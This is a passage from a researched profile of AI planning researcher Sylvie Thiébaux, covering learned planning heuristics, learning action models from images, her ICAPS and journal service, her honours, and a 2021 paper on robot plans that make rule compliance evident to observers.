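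The change loses little in principle, because if this algorithm cannot distinguish two graphs, the usual graph neural networks cannot either. It also avoids the networks' heavy matrix calculations. *Graph Learning for Planning* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports much shorter training times and far fewer learned parameters, often by several orders of magnitude.

They also compared how many problems each method solved. The classical test set had 900 problems from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, each with a 30-minute limit. The numeric set used eight of the ten problem types, in versions that include quantities such as fuel.

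| Planner | Classical problems solved | Numeric problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest conventional planner | 557 | 369 |
| Graph neural network, estimating cost | 413 | 319 |
| Weisfeiler-Leman features, estimating cost | 502 | 379 |
| Weisfeiler-Leman features, ranking states | 520 | 445 |

The last row reflects a change in the training objective. A greedy search explores the most promising state next, so it only needs the states to be ranked correctly. If three states have true costs of 2, 3 and 9, estimates of 10, 20 and 30 guide the search equally well.

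LAMA, the strongest conventional planner, beat every individual learned heuristic on classical problems. The learned approach overtook it only when the researchers chose the best settings for each problem type (580) or ran several settings in parallel (619). These comparisons are not quite like for like, because LAMA had no such tuning and needs no training examples, but it uses a more sophisticated search.

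#### Results from 2025 and 2026

More elaborate features did not improve results. Chen (2025), in *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, tested 1,152 combinations of settings in over a million planning runs of up to a minute each. The best combination solved 447 of the 900 problems, compared with 398 for the original settings, and used one round of recolouring instead of four. Variants that can distinguish more graphs solved at most 314, largely because they took longer to compute. Success in training was also a poor predictor of success in planning, so developers cannot choose a good model from training scores alone.

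In *Learning Efficiency Meets Symmetry Breaking*, Bai, Thiébaux and Trevizan (2025) addressed another source of wasted effort, the exploration of equivalent situations. For example, sending either of two identical trucks from the same depot leads to equivalent situations. They designed a graph that reveals such symmetries, so that the search can skip the duplicates.

A group at the University of South Carolina has used the Weisfeiler-Leman features for a different purpose, to predict the next state in a plan. In *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026) trained small models on these features and tested them on problems larger than any in training. In the blocks world, their best model learned from nine problems and solved 50% of the larger ones, compared with 13% for the best transformer, the type of neural network behind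 language models. On a task with a robot gripper, it solved 42%, compared with 79% for the transformer, and neither solved any of the larger logistics problems. When the researchers replaced the features with a fixed slot for each object, their models solved none of the larger blocks problems.

Thiébaux presented the GOOSE research in a keynote at KR 2025, a knowledge representation conference held in Melbourne that November. In her abstract in KR's *Invited Speakers* (2025), she raised the possibility of learned heuristics soon replacing existing ones. The 2024 results support this better for numeric planning than for classical planning. In numeric planning, a single learned heuristic already beat the conventional planners.

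### Learning actions from images

All these planners need an action model, which states when each action is possible and what it changes. Experts usually write it by hand. Thiébaux has worked with Stephen Gould and Kai Xi, a doctoral student at ANU, on learning such models from images. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Lifted Action Models from Visual Traces* (2024) describes their first system, ROSAME, which had to be given the action that took place between one image and the next. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) removed that requirement and won the best paper award at the 2026 ICAPS conference.

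The program receives an exact description of the first and last states and an image of each state in between. It also receives a list of the objects, the kinds of fact that can hold, and the name of each action with the types of object it involves. It has to infer what each image shows, which action leads from each state to the next, and the rules of every action.

One neural network reads the states from the images, a second infers the actions, and ROSAME learns the rules. Training rewards consistency among the three, so their outputs may be consistent but false. If the first network misreads a stacked block as lying on the table, ROSAME may learn that stacking puts blocks on the table, and this rule then seems to confirm the misreading. Similar actions are also easy to confuse. For example, picking a block up from the table and lifting it off another block differ only in where the block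 was before.

The team's remedy was a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. In each round of training after the first 50, the program takes three or four image sequences and finds states, actions and rules that are logically consistent and as close as possible to the networks' predictions. Suppose the networks predict with probability 0.9 that the robot is holding block A and with probability 0.6 that A is on the table, and no consistent set of rules allows both. The penalty for rejecting a prediction with probability p is 2p − 1, which is 0.8 for the first prediction and 0.2 for the second, so the program rejects the second. The program's corrected answers become training labels for the networks. Each label loses 1% of its weight per round, because early corrections are often wrong.

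The tests used five standard puzzles, with 2,000 computer-generated sequences for each. The blocks world appeared in two visual styles, one of which used handwritten characters as blocks.

| Puzzle | Actions per sequence | Facts read correctly | Actions identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 9 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 8-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 5 | 99.8% | 92.6% |
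| Blocks world, drawn images | 3 | 99.3% | 88.7% |
| Blocks world, handwritten characters | 3 | 97.8% | 85.3% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 | 98.6% | 81.4% |

The program recovered the correct rules in every case. It did so for the Tower of Hanoi even though it misidentified almost one action in five, probably because each rule draws on evidence from many sequences. On logistics and the 8-puzzle, the neural networks found the right rules without the optimisation step's corrections, so that step mattered only for the other puzzles.

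Thiébaux told ANU (2026) that such models suit long-term planning, in which a system must link many actions to reach a goal. ANU's article gives the example of a robot in an unfamiliar place. The experiments are still much simpler than that, using short sequences, few objects and a vocabulary supplied in advance. Longer sequences are difficult because the time needed for the corrections grows rapidly. The method also requires every image to show the complete state, which a robot's camera rarely captures. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a method for sequences with missing or incomplete images.

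## Service to the field, honours and public views

### ICAPS

Thiébaux has helped to run ICAPS, the conference that gave her team its 2026 best paper award, since 2007. ICAPS was formed early in the 2000s by merging the American AIPS meetings with separate European ones, both of which go back to the 1990s. In its awards for influential papers, ICAPS (2018) credits work from 1994, 2000 and 2002 to AIPS and a 2004 paper to ICAPS. Thiébaux attended the earlier meetings from 1992, when she was a master's student. Her first was probably AIPS, because she was then studying in Florida. In 1993 she presented her early work on unfinished plans at the European workshop in Vadstena.

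She told ANU in 2026 that planning researchers send their best work to ICAPS rather than to the big AI conferences. She also described the community as very welcoming to newcomers. ICAPS 2025 took place in Melbourne alongside two other conferences, and the three together drew only several hundred people.

An executive council governs the series. It chooses the venues, reviews proposals from would-be organisers, checks the finances and oversees the current conference. Its members have all chaired an earlier ICAPS conference or its programme. Each year the council elects two new members, normally from that year's organisers, for terms of about six years.

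The council elected Thiébaux and Mark Boddy after the 2007 conference. ICAPS lists her as conference liaison after the 2008 conference, president-elect after the 2010 and 2011 conferences, and president after the 2012 and 2013 conferences. Her term was due to end in 2013 but was extended under the bylaws, and Chris Beck took over as president in 2014.

ANU instead dates her presidency to 2010–2012. The council's own list is more reliable because it names the officers after every conference, and it has Shlomo Zilberstein as president after the 2010 and 2011 conferences. In that list, Zilberstein, Thiébaux and Beck each spent two years as president-elect and then two as president. ANU's dates fit her time as president-elect, so ANU probably confused the two offices in its article.

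The same article says she organised the 2007 and 2022 conferences. In 2022 she was programme chair, responsible for selecting the papers, according to the CV that she and her colleagues submitted with their HEROIC application. Her post in 2007 is less certain, but the council's membership rule implies that she was either conference chair or programme chair.

Some of her former students now help to run the ICAPS conference too. Charles Gretton, who wrote his doctorate under her and is now an associate professor at ANU, was sponsorship chair in 2025. By the time of the HEROIC application, she had supervised 16 postdoctoral researchers and 19 doctoral students, three of whom were still working on their theses. ICAPS holds a summer school for doctoral students just before the conference so that they already know some people when it starts. In the ANU article, Thiébaux advised these students not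 to censor themselves, saying that she had been quite outspoken when she was young and believed it had helped her.

### Journal editing and AAAI

Thiébaux has been an editor-in-chief of *Artificial Intelligence* since 2019. The journal dates from 1970 and is one of the oldest in the field. She and Slaney published their main blocks-world paper there. She was previously an associate editor of the same journal and of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, whose *Volume 43 MastHead* lists her name.

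Elsevier publishes *Artificial Intelligence*, but a division of IJCAI, which runs one of the main international AI conferences, handles the editorial work under contract. The editors-in-chief oversee that work and sit on the steering committee, which makes the major organisational and financial decisions. The committee manages about US$160,000 a year that the arrangement with Elsevier provides to promote AI research. Most of it goes to events through open calls, and the rest helps students attend the IJCAI conference.

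She appears to still hold the editorship. Artificial Intelligence Journal's *Organization and Governance* page lists her and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford as the two editors-in-chief. The page is undated, but IJCAI lists both on the steering committee beside a funding call that closed in February 2026. The committee also has seats for non-editors, so her membership is good evidence, but not proof, that she is still an editor.

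She has also served on the council of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American association in the field, though her CV doesn't include the dates. According to the CV, she is regularly an area chair or senior programme committee member for AAAI, ICAPS and two other conferences. People in these roles supervise reviewers and recommend which papers to accept. ICAPS named her its outstanding leading committee member in 2018, and AAAI gave her a similar award in 2020.

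### Fellowships and paper awards

AAAI elected Thiébaux a fellow in 2020, in a group of ten that included the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as Thomas Schiex, who now works with her on the HEROIC chair. Members nominate candidates, and a committee of nine existing fellows chooses among them. The committee looks for significant contributions, usually sustained over at least ten years, and can also consider leadership in scientific organisations. AAAI cited Thiébaux for her work on planning and scheduling algorithms and their practical uses, and for her "service to the AI community".

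The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) made her a fellow in 2026. Its citation is for automated planning and decision-making under uncertainty, the subject of her thesis, but the accompanying text focuses on her work combining neural networks with planning (EurAI, 2026). EurAI counts her among the pioneers in this area and refers to eight years of contributions, which goes back to the 2018 presentation of Action Schema Networks. Jesse Davis of KU Leuven, one of her partners in TUPLES, became a fellow in the same year for machine learning and sports analytics.

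Besides the energy-industry awards for the Bruny Island trial, her CV lists five paper awards from 2014 to 2017, without titles:

| Year | Award | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best Student Paper, ICAPS | Not identified |
| 2014 | Distinguished Paper, Power Systems Computation Conference | Not identified |
| 2015 | Best Paper, ACM e-Energy | Not identified |
| 2016 | Best Paper, ICAPS | Probably the i-dual paper |
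| 2017 | Best Paper, ICAPS | *Occupation Measure Heuristics for Probabilistic Planning* |

The match for 2017 is secure because ICAPS (2017) gives the winner almost the same title as a paper that she wrote with Trevizan and Patrik Haslum and lists on her CV. The evidence for 2016 is indirect, because it rests on the i-dual paper being the only one from that year's ICAPS among the five she selected for the CV.

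The 2017 paper improved the estimates that guide a planner when actions have uncertain outcomes. Earlier heuristics treated each action's outcome as the planner's choice. For the robot arm that drops block B three times in ten, such a heuristic counts one attempt at placing B, although the arm needs about 1.43 on average.

Trevizan, Thiébaux and Haslum instead estimated the expected number of attempts. They applied the same kind of variables as i-dual to several simplified versions of the problem, each of which follows a single feature, such as the position of one block. A linear program then keeps the expected number of uses of each action the same in every version. The arm also drops A one time in ten, so placing A takes about 1.11 attempts on average. In the three-block puzzle, the method can therefore raise the estimate from 3 moves to the true average of about 3.5 (1 for C, 1.43 for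 B and 1.11 for A). On her ANU homepage, Thiébaux describes the resulting heuristics as the first for these problems to take probabilities into account.

She has also given plenary lectures at the French national AI conference in 2019 and the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020.

### Humanising Machine Intelligence

Thiébaux's homepage lists Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI), a project that combines computer science with philosophy and the social sciences, with the stated aim of "a more ethical future for AI". The ANU School of Philosophy announced the project in nearly the same words. Thiébaux and two colleagues also list HMI as their affiliation on a conference poster.

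ANU set up the project in 2019 under the philosopher Seth Lazar and promised it more than A$1.5 million a year for at least three years. Lazar told ANU that AI cannot be morally neutral, so a society has to decide which values to build into it, and should do so democratically. By 2023 the director was Lexing Xie (UT Austin, 2023). Xie had worked with Thiébaux on Action Schema Networks.

HMI had ten chief investigators from five disciplines by 2020. Thiébaux was probably one of them, since she lists HMI among her research projects, but the call for doctoral students that gives the number does not name them (ANU, 2020). The call described four research themes. The one on algorithmic ethics covered how to build moral considerations into systems that act without a person approving each step, and it included planning algorithms. ANU wrote that AI has a mathematical account of how to make a series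 of decisions over time, but moral philosophy has no equivalent. Another theme, on how people and AI systems interact, covered ways for a system to assure people that it is doing the right thing, a problem that Thiébaux's paper for the project addresses.

### Plans that signal compliance

People often see only part of what a robot does. In *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance* (2021), Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux argue that in such cases a robot should both obey the rules and choose a plan that an observer cannot reasonably mistake for a forbidden one. Otherwise people may distrust the robot or interfere unnecessarily, which can be dangerous.

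Their example is a truck that must take a package from a depot to a customer and return. The truck may drive through an area C only when empty. At a few other places it can send the observer a message, at a cost of 0.1. A message gives the truck's location but not the time or the direction of travel. The observer receives the messages only after the truck has returned, in the order the truck sent them.

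Suppose the road through C costs 2 each way and a road past B1 costs 3. A longer road, which passes B2 and then B3 at even intervals, costs 4. The lowest-cost way to obey the rule is to go out past B1 and come back empty through C, for a total of 5. Whether this convinces the observer depends on what a rule-breaking truck could have done while sending the same messages.

| Permitted plan | Messages | Cost | Cheapest forbidden plan with the same messages | Cost |
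|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out past B1, back through C | None | 5 | Through C both ways | 4 |
| Out past B1, back through C | B1 | 5.1 | Out through C, back past B1 | 5.1 |
| Out past B2 and B3, back through C | B2, then B3 | 6.2 | Into C and back to the depot, then out past B2 and B3, back through C | 8.2 |

If the truck sends nothing, the observer has good reason to suspect that it broke the rule, because doing so would have been easier. A message from B1 leaves the question open, since the truck could have passed B1 on the way home. Messages from B2 and then B3 settle it, because a truck that had broken the rule and was coming home by that road would reach B3 first, and could send the messages in this order only by making a pointless detour.

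Under the paper's test, a permitted plan is acceptable if the lowest-cost forbidden plan that looks the same costs at least a chosen amount more. If that amount is 1, only the last plan in the table passes, and removing the doubt raises the truck's cost from 5 to 6.2. To find such a plan, the algorithm computes the lowest-cost permitted plan and the lowest-cost forbidden plan that matches it. If the difference in cost is too small, the algorithm rules out that sequence of messages and starts again.

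This can take a lot of computation. Grastien and colleagues proved that deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Their experiments were preliminary. The test also assumes that the truck's operator would not waste money, so it offers little reassurance if the operator has some other reason to take the package through C.

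Benn and Grastien addressed the same problem in *Reducing moral ambiguity in partially observed human–robot interactions* (2021), a journal article published the same month. Thiébaux was not a co-author.

### Statements about AI

Thiébaux gave her most general account of her work in the undated profile by the ANU Gender Institute. It is probably from about 2012, because it describes the territory government's funding for NICTA as recent and a Mars rover as a timely example. NASA's Curiosity rover landed in August of that year.

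She said that most people associate AI with robots and attempts to replicate human intelligence, whereas her own work was about "giving it a helping hand". She meant help with problems that have too many variables and combinations for a person to work through. Her example was the rover, because someone has to choose and schedule its actions so that it completes as many experiments as possible, which is very difficult to do by hand. In the same profile, she also recommended computer science to women, partly because they could write programs that do things "beyond the scope of what humans can do".

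Her later statements about trust concern the properties that planning software should have. On her homepage, she writes that TUPLES's hybrid methods should be transparent, robust, safe and able to handle large problems. The 2021 paper goes further for robots that work partly out of sight, proposing that they should make their good conduct evident even when this makes them less efficient.

In ANU's 2026 article on its planning group, Thiébaux's colleagues draw sharper comparisons with other kinds of AI. Rahul Shome, a robotics researcher, said that a planning system can explain why it does one thing and not another, and that large language models tend to be less transparent. Gretton called planning the technology that lets machines deliberate in a safe and trustworthy way. Thiébaux herself spoke about the ICAPS community and its young researchers.
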